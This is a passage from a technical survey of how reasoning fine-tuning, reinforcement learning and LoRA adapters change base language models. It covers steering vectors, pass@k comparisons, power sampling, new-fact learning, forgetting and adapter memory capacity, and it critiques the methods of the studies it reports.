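Some directions in a base model do not produce the behaviour they are associated with. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long working before they answer, and they often backtrack, giving up one approach to try another. DeepSeek-R1's developers also fine-tuned smaller models on its written solutions, a form of SFT called distillation. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* that adding a certain vector to these distilled models makes them backtrack more, and subtracting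 it makes them backtrack less.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for this direction in a model that had not been distilled. They had the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. Then they ran the original Llama on the same text, averaged its tenth-layer activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted their average over the whole text.

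Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model triggered backtracking about as well as adding a direction taken from the distilled model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the original Llama backtrack.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction stands for something abstract, which both models represent but only the distilled one uses to backtrack. It doesn't point towards tokens like "wait", so it doesn't simply make them more likely. The original Llama was processing another model's solutions at the time, so the direction may reflect a prediction that the writer was about to backtrack. Representing that would help a model predict text, even if it never backtracked in its own answers.

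Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models and found only part of the mechanism. The direction was present in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and sometimes absent before backtracking. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" more often, though less than their direction did. Still, someone who undid the fine-tuning would find the direction in Llama's activations, but adding it would not bring back the behaviour. As in the circuit studies, fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing direction to behaviour it didn't previously affect.

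### Letting the reasoning model choose the moment

Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a reasoning model's ability from a pretrained model and a few steering vectors. They used nine pairs of pretrained and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which applies reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models. Another four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

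For each pair, they used the reasoning model's activations to automatically sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as breaking down the problem or performing a calculation. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the pretrained model's activations, made that model more likely to write the token the reasoning model had written next. A small network set the strength of the vectors.

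On a new problem, both models process the text so far. If they would choose the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If their choices differ, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and adds that category's vector to the pretrained model's activations, and the pretrained model then chooses the token. In the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrid added a vector at only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

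The cleanest comparison is between two reasoning models that started from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, and ended with similar scores.

| Reasoning model | Test | Pretrained | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
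| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

On average over three tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. (The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.)

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches new kinds. This fits Li and Liu's point that SFT on a stronger teacher's answers can teach the learner something it would never have produced itself. The larger distilled models recovered more of the gap than the smaller ones, perhaps because larger pretrained models already have more of the teacher's kinds of reasoning.

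The main weakness is that the hybrid can't run without the reasoning model, which has to process every token and select where to intervene and which category to use. Choosing categories at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. With random positions, it fell to 28% for the 32-billion-parameter pair and below zero for a 1.5-billion-parameter pair. The researchers rightly take this as confirmation that timing matters, but it also shows how much of the result depends on the trained model.

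They argue that so few interventions can't carry enough information to give away the answers, but this isn't obvious. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the reasoning model steps in at 50 of them, choosing among ten categories each time. The choices of category could carry about 166 bits and the choices of position about 235 more, while an answer that is a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. Nobody has shown that the hybrid passes on answers in this way, and categories like "performing a calculation" would be an awkward code for them. But the reasoning model could also improve the hybrid's score without passing on any answers, by stepping in whenever a mistake is about to happen.

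The prompts also differed. The pretrained models and the hybrids received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. The 32-billion-parameter pretrained model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the bare prompt lowered its score. A better prompt alone might therefore have recovered some of the same gap. The prompt difference can't explain the contrast between the two kinds of training, since both rows for each test in the table start from the same pretrained model.

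The low figure for distillation is the less certain half of the result because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their method may have failed to find the right vectors. The backtracking study also found that a distilled model relied on a direction its base model already had, so even when distillation produces new behaviour, some components of that behaviour may come from the base model.

For reinforcement learning, the fixed vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for every layer avoid the main objection. They need no second model while the base model is answering, and the same vectors act at every token, so the frozen weights must determine when the model calculates and when it checks. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained about 20 points on GSM8K even after subtracting the 50 that may have come from boxing the answer.

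## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

The steering results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has. A simpler way to check this is to ask the unmodified base model the same question many times. The training probably added something if the base model never finds an answer that the trained model gives, but if it finds that answer once in fifty attempts, the training may only have made the model give it more often.

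### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% success rate on a problem will usually fail on a single attempt. But the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is about 87%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

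Because of this averaging, one model can lead at small k and another at large k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 20% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time, while the trained model always solves the easier one and never the harder one. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50% on average and the base model 11%. With 100 attempts, the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model scores about 93%.

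*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models at small k, but the base models caught up or overtook them at large k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 7,500 competition problems with GRPO, a common form of RLVR that scores each attempt against the others on the same problem.

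| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

AIME is an American school contest. Its 2025 edition has only 30 problems, so the gap in the last row is two problems, compared with 16 problems on MATH-500.

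The pattern suggests that training selects among answers the base model can already give. If the base model solves nearly everything the trained model does, given enough attempts, training only had to make the correct answers more frequent, as in the formula that multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. The drop at large k also fits, because making one way of solving a problem more likely leaves less probability for others.

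However, pass@k usually checks only the final answer, which a model can get right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Real models don't guess evenly, so subtracting these figures from their scores wouldn't properly correct for luck. But if a base model catches up only after a thousand attempts at such a test, its score is not clear evidence that it can do the reasoning.

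### Problems gained and problems lost

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in average pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from training, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. In their set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on that problem therefore can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives, which may stop it from solving other problems, an effect they call overtraining.

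In one long run with a simpler form of RLVR, average accuracy on two harder tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept almost all of the accuracy gain.

They also looked at individual problems from those two tests and AIME 2025. The base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts at each. After training, the model could solve 38 of them but could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

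The evidence that the 38 newly solved problems represent new ability is thin. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has a 43% chance of giving no correct answer in 256 attempts, and it may well give one in the next 256 without any training in between. For 21 of the 38, the trained model gave only one correct answer in 256 attempts. It gave five or more for only three problems, and Chen and colleagues calculate that five is the number at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since the base model gave at least five correct answers on 32 of the lost problems.

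In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. They count this as an expansion of what the model can do, but it also fits the selection view. Since every attempt in this training was wrong, the updates could only make wrong answers less likely. The correct solutions that appeared afterwards were therefore probably ones the model could already write but rarely did.

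A practical method based on the same idea gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On the three larger tests, pass@256 rose by 0.4 points or less. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by splitting training into two stages. Let π(v) be the probability that the model picks token v at some point, and A(v) how much better than average its answers do when it picks v. An update then changes the score of v, on average, in proportion to

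π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

where the sum runs over all other tokens u. The π(v) at the front means that a token the model almost never picks hardly moves, however good it is. Early training therefore strengthens good choices that are already common, and the model's range narrows. Once a common choice is near certainty, 1 − π(v) is close to zero and its growth stalls. If the model then happens to pick a rarer, better token, that token can gain at the expense of the common one, and the range widens again.

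The account explains why short and long runs might give opposite results. It doesn't fit the timing in Chen and colleagues' run, where the number of newly solved problems fell from 70 after the second pass through the data to 38 after the twentieth. That run had only 140 updates, though, so it may never have reached the second stage. The second stage depends on the model picking the better token at least occasionally, which limits how new the resulting ability can be.

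### Tasks the base model never solves

The strongest replies to Yue and colleagues come from tasks on which the starting model scores zero no matter how many times it tries. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming problems called DELTA for this purpose. One part, Manufactoria, is based on an old puzzle game in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

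Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. If that covers all 100 test problems, it failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate was below roughly 0.02%. After reinforcement learning on 742 other problems from the same family, it solved all the problems it had failed before. A program has to pass every test case, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

Ordinary RLVR failed here because the model never succeeded and so never received a reward. Sun and colleagues first had to give partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This raised the rate of full solutions, though it stayed below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only full solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

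They see this as proof that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the model couldn't carry out before, and I think that counts as teaching by most definitions.

The partial credit matters, though, because it gave the model information about each program that a pass or fail would not have. Even with it, the rate of full solutions on a harder Manufactoria family stayed at zero throughout. When Sun and colleagues replaced the partial credit with practice on easier families, the model learned the task after practising related pattern matching, but not after problems about comparing numbers.

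Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, report a similar result for a model that reads images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to write down the moves through pictured mazes with paths of up to five steps. With 1,024 attempts per maze, the untrained model solved none of the mazes with five, six or seven steps, while the trained model solved 100%, 41% and 14%. Neither model solved any mazes with eight or more steps.

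These figures are less impressive than they look. There are 4^5 = 1,024 possible sequences of five moves in four directions, so random sequences of the right length would solve about 63% of the five-step mazes in 1,024 attempts, along with about 22% of the six-step mazes and 6% of the seven-step ones. The untrained model did much worse than random on the five-step mazes, which suggests a systematic fault, such as misreading the picture, more than a lack of planning ability. The trained model's accuracy on a single attempt is better evidence. At five steps it was 7.6%, compared with 0.1% for random moves.

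The reward again gave partial credit, this time for every correct move before the first mistake. Because the checker compared each answer with the known path, the training came closer than RLVR usually does to showing the model the solution.

Both studies also started from instruction-tuned models. If such a model scores zero, that doesn't prove the pretrained model it was tuned from would also have scored zero.

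### Joining steps the model already knows

Many reasoning problems lie between these cases, because the base model can do each step but rarely completes all of them. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with four made-up systems of algebra, including one for adding numbers written in a cipher. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five.

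If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Raising p from 30% to 70% therefore raises the success rate of a five-step chain from 0.24% to 17%. A seemingly moderate improvement on single steps can thus make solving a long problem about 70 times more likely.

Wang and colleagues tested trained models on problems that the same models had failed in all 128 attempts before training. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted a problem as newly solved only if at least 12.5% of the trained model's attempts were correct. By this standard, the models newly solved 22.6% of the problems, with an average success rate of about 60% on those. The product of the success rates on single steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Llama and Gemma got worse at some single operations they had been good at.

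Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, but in their own example the base model already had most of what the task required, and training made it reliable. Whether a model counts as capable here depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, so it would usually count as incapable. Given 1,000 attempts, it would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. If someone could check each step separately, completing all five would take about 17 single-step attempts on average.

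*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides stronger evidence that training can build a new procedure. The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters with fixed rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". The pretraining data showed rules applied one at a time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reduce a long string to a single target letter, rewarding it only for correctly formatted solutions that ended in that letter.

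The model had 256 tokens for each solution, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. The trained model learned to solve such problems within 16 attempts. It did this by merging rules, for example by shortening "bae" directly to "a" instead of going through "bc". These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, and the model then reused them on new problems.

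The reward didn't check whether a shortcut was valid, so the model could also have learned to use invalid ones. It mostly didn't, because reinforcement learning used failed attempts as well as successful ones. If an invalid step was more common in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same problem, the update made that step less likely. When Abdulsalam and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model only on its own successful solutions, it copied everything in them, including invalid steps that had happened to do no harm.

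A repeat of the experiment had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits within a length limit. SFT first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify this way within the limit, using 16 attempts per circuit. The SFT version rarely solved any of them with 1,024 attempts each. The model trained with reinforcement learning also applied one shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, although no example had shown the shortcut and no training problem had required it.

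This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create procedures that the starting model practically never writes. But the problems were hard because of the length limit. If allowed to write more, the starting model might have solved some of them step by step, so the new procedure doesn't always give the model a new ability to get the answer.

### What the base model must already have

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining to find out what reinforcement learning needs to build on. Two versions of the small transformer were pretrained on data with about the same proportion of shortening steps, but these steps tended to follow one another in only one version's data. That version later developed the merged rules, while the other developed far fewer. Evidently the model needed some practice in applying several rules in a row, as well as a grasp of the individual rules.

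Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, reach a related conclusion mathematically. They assume that a model already has a fixed set of skills and only has to learn which one to use at each step. For each skill at each step, they define the ratio

ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses the skill here) / P(correct answer | it uses another)

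Training makes the skill more likely at that step if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. If the right skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, training finds the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length.

The ratio depends on how well the model handles later steps. If the right first step leads to a correct answer 1% of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later, and a crude shortcut leads to one 2% of the time, then ρ for the right step is about 0.5 and training will teach the model the shortcut. A weak base model can therefore fail to learn a sequence even when it has every skill the sequence requires. The proof assumes that training never changes the model's skills, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning could also create a new skill.

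### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers likelier, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling. They raise the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α and draw answers in proportion to the result:

q(y) = p(y)^α / Z

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for the answer y, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This formula contains no reward, unlike the one for reinforcement learning, so it can only help if the base model already tends to assign higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones.

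Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, while lowering the temperature, the usual way of making a model stick to likely tokens, sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins its answer with "a" 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with "b" and chooses evenly among three continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. With α = 4, power sampling begins with "a" 84% of the time, because the one answer that starts with "a" is the most likely. At the equivalent low temperature, the model begins with "a" only 16% of the time, because "b" is the more likely first token.

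Nobody can calculate Z for real answers because there are far too many of them, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The model writes part of an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block of text. On MATH-500, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

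| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

Karan and Du describe these results as on a par with reinforcement learning. Power sampling scored 3 to 4 points below GRPO on mathematics, the subject used for the GRPO training. It scored higher on programming, but the GRPO training had not included any. Much of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, which by itself closed two thirds of the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its GRPO-trained version on MATH-500.

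Their largest gap was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where power sampling scored 73.2% and GRPO 13.4%. That gap is better evidence about the training run than about power sampling, because GRPO had lowered the model's score from 21.3% and barely improved its mathematics.

Still, this strongly supports the selection view on problems of moderate difficulty. Power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from GRPO on MATH-500 for both Qwen models, without using examples or a checker. It also kept more variety than GRPO did, so its pass@k was higher at every k above 1.

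### Where the trained model still leads

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems and against stronger training. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, models trained with reinforcement learning were 5.8 to 13.6 points ahead of power sampling, depending on the year and model size. Power sampling did no better there than always choosing the most likely token. Even on MATH-500, where it did help, the trained models were about 10 points ahead.

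Part of this may be due to the approximation. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that contained no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in endless repetition. Language models assign high probability to repetitive text, so favouring probable text can make repetition worse. More rewriting or a longer limit might give different results, but for now the claim that sampling can match reinforcement learning doesn't extend to hard problems.

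Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that produced the gain. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version trained with GRPO. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and the base model generated every other token. The table shows accuracy on all 120 problems from four years of AIME.

| Method | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
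|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, base model's likeliest token where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token where the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. These always included the opening "Alright", which anyone can type, much like the "To" that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But most of the gain came from the trained model's later choices. It writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, for instance, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't produce the same benefit.

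These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent means the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. It also had to read every token to determine where to intervene. The trained model could therefore be supplying some of the reasoning, a weakness this method shares with the hybrid of a base model and steering vectors. The method does show that the base model can continue competently from tokens it wouldn't usually choose.

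The combination also kept more variety than the trained model alone. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4%.

### What this means for the base weights

In each of these studies, the starting model is what would be left after detaching an adapter trained in the same way. Where the pass@k curves meet at a small k, that model has lost very little. In the first table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs about four attempts at a MATH-500 problem to do better than the trained version does in one. Somebody who can check the answers, for example by running code against tests, can recover the ability by drawing a few more samples. Without a checker, they would need voting or power sampling, which recover less on hard problems. A tiny update such as TinyLoRA's 13 parameters fits this case, because the trained model still relies almost entirely on the frozen weights.

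If fine-tuning taught a model to combine skills it already had, then without the adapter the base model can still do each step but can't reliably put the steps together. How hard it is to recover the combined skill depends on how well someone can supervise the steps. Wang and colleagues' problems would be easy to solve with the base model for a person who can check each operation, but hard for one who sees only the final answer. The merged rules that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed would disappear with the adapter, although applying the rules separately, which is slower, might still work.

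The Manufactoria result implies the most about what detaching an adapter can remove. The model could learn the task from its starting weights, but no realistic amount of sampling from them would have produced a solution. To get the ability back after that, someone would need suitable problems, a reward with partial credit and a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues' model made 768 attempts per training step, so the 450 steps before its sudden improvement took about 346,000 attempts.

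## When fine-tuning adds knowledge the base model lacks

The Manufactoria model needed hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn a new skill. Facts are a simpler case, because nobody can work out an invented person's phone number by reasoning. If a model gives the right number after fine-tuning, it must have learned the number from the training data.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that during supervised fine-tuning, models learned new facts more slowly than facts they already knew, and hallucinated more once they had learned the new ones. Later experiments show that even a small adapter can learn thousands of new facts, although the model often can do little more than repeat them.

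### Making sure that a fact is new

The surest way to fine-tune on facts the base model lacks is to invent them. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gave invented people randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a phone book of fictional names.

Real events work too, if they happened after the model's training data ended. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on English text published before 1931, and tests it on 1,000 later facts, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. (The tested version had also been instruction-tuned, so some later knowledge could have leaked in at that stage.)

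Made-up languages can test whether fine-tuning adds a new skill as well as new facts. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) creates them by encrypting Latin or French text, so the words are new, though much of the grammar probably isn't. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, used existing ones such as Klingon, which is riskier because the base model may have already learned from dictionaries and texts that fans put online.

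Other researchers choose real facts and check that the base model can't recall them. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 21,036 questions from the database DBpedia, using several different prompts. They classed 14,373 of the facts as unknown because the model never gave the right answer. But DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, which Llama was almost certainly trained on. Some of the "unknown" facts may therefore be latent, and an adapter trained on them may partly elicit knowledge the model already had.

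### How many repetitions a fact needs

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* includes a cleaner test. The researchers hid random secrets, including eight-digit numbers that each take 26.4 bits to specify, in the training data for a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. After three passes over the data, they measured how many of those bits the adapter had stored. The number of missing bits roughly indicates how likely the model is to produce the whole number when asked.

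| Copies in the training data | Times seen in training | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Typical chance of the right number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

Shorter secrets need less repetition. After the model had seen a two-digit code 12 times, the adapter had stored 5.4 of the code's 6.6 bits, giving the model a nearly one-in-two chance of producing it correctly.

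The model learned none of the secrets from reinforcement learning on the same data, because it hardly ever produced one that could be rewarded. Even a two-digit code with 64 copies in the data came up at most ten times in 1,536 attempts. RLVR is therefore a poor way to teach arbitrary facts.

The number of repetitions needed also depends on the training settings. Pletenev and colleagues trained on each question ten times and used a higher learning rate. Their rank-1 adapters learned all of 500 unknown facts and 98% of 3,000. With ten paraphrases of each question, the adapter learned 99% of the 3,000 and did so sooner. But the test repeated questions from the training data, so it doesn't show whether the model could answer reworded versions.

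### New wordings and new uses

A model that has seen a fact in only one sentence may learn little more than that sentence. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work in which five rewordings were enough for knowledge to generalise, but uses 200 to 300 short documents in each language for each invented entity. Manuals and other specialist documents seldom restate facts like this, as Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *KItCAT*. Paraphrasing such documents usually takes a powerful language model, so *KItCAT* instead varies the text by replacing random words in the input.

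Back and colleagues compared ways of training an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on 15 recent research papers. A language model graded the adapted model's answers to questions about the papers. Training on the original text gave an average grade of 3.2, and training on questions and answers written from that text gave 5.9. Adding the original text, summaries and rewritten versions to the questions and answers raised the grade to 6.8. On Qwen3-8B, switching from the original text to questions and answers helped less, raising the grade from 4.6 to 5.4. Some of the gain may have come from practice at answering questions, since the test also used questions.

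Drawing conclusions from new facts is much harder for a model than recalling them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could recall 4% to 6% of a sample of the facts. Afterwards they recalled at least 97% of the training facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required using two of those facts in sequence. For example, one model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and was then asked which drug targets proteins expressed in embryos.

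The models did better, at 77% to 98%, when they had to find what two facts had in common. But the answer to such a question is also the answer to a question about either fact alone, so a model can often get it right by repeating what it memorised.

Dai and colleagues think the models store new facts in layers where their existing reasoning can't use them. To test this, they copied the activations for the name in the question from one layer to another within the same model. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the two-step biomedical questions from 18% to 46%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 12% to 50%. These are upper limits, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the layers that worked best. Still, copying activations adds no facts, so the models had failed at least some questions despite having stored the facts they needed.

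An adapter may therefore store a fact without connecting it to the base model's reasoning.

### What the model forgets

New facts can also displace old ones. Pletenev and colleagues sorted facts by how reliably the model answered before and after training. When the training data contained only ten new facts, more than ten times as many facts got worse as got better. Adding ten well-known facts for each new one reduced the ratio to about two to one, but with 3,000 new facts, the model then learned only 48% of them in the same number of passes. The adapted models also scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and were less likely to decline to answer.

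Much of this loss may be temporary. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of real facts it already knew. That recall collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new facts, then recovered as it learned them, even though the old facts never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Recall then declined again, more slowly.

The researchers think early training pushes the activations for all facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the model favours the new answers. When the researchers removed the strongest single direction from each matrix's weight change, most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products whose makers the model didn't know, the old facts did not recover on their own,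 but the same edit restored most of them.

A network can also run out of capacity to learn more without forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter. It then couldn't improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without this loss, provided that the Spanish training penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself.

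In another of their experiments, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. But they used the same low learning rate for both, and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The comparison therefore probably understates what LoRA can learn.

With an adapter, all this forgetting ends when someone detaches it, because W stayed frozen.

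### How much an adapter can store

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* is the source of the earlier figure of at least 2 bits per parameter. It measures capacity with sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter has stored the other 504. The researchers added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of trained parameters.

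On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. The amount stored also depended heavily on where the adapter was placed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while one of about the same size on the attention matrices stored 0.53.

The base model's knowledge hardly affected how much an adapter could memorise. An adapter on a network with random weights stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained version, once training could also adjust the overall scale of the token scores. Information memorised this way is stored only in the adapter.

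A rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. An eight-digit number takes 26.4 bits, so in principle the adapter has room for about 3 million of them.

Real adapters often fail long before that. *User as Engram* (2026) reports that rank 8 was enough for 100 personal facts, but even a rank-64 adapter recalled only 38% of 1,000. A thousand short facts take up far less than 10 megabytes, so the problem was probably the training. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence of this using a phone book. With ordinary training, a rank-64 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B got 59% of the numbers exactly right. An adapter of the same size got all of them right when training concentrated on the tokens it hadn't yet learned. One wrong digit makes the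 whole number wrong, and much of ordinary training goes to digits the adapter already gets right.

An adapter's capacity becomes the limit when there is a lot of text to learn. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a typical dataset holds about 1 bit per token, so the adapter in the example could memorise around 80 million tokens. In the lab's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of typical post-training size, as long as it was applied to the MLP layers. When the data held more information than the adapter could store, LoRA kept learning, but more slowly than full fine-tuning.

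This helps explain why low-rank adapters did much worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025), including in runs on about 20 billion tokens of text. By the same estimate, that much text is 250 times what the example adapter could hold. The 250-fold figure is on the high side, though, because a model can get better at programming without memorising every line it reads.

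### Most updates are mixed

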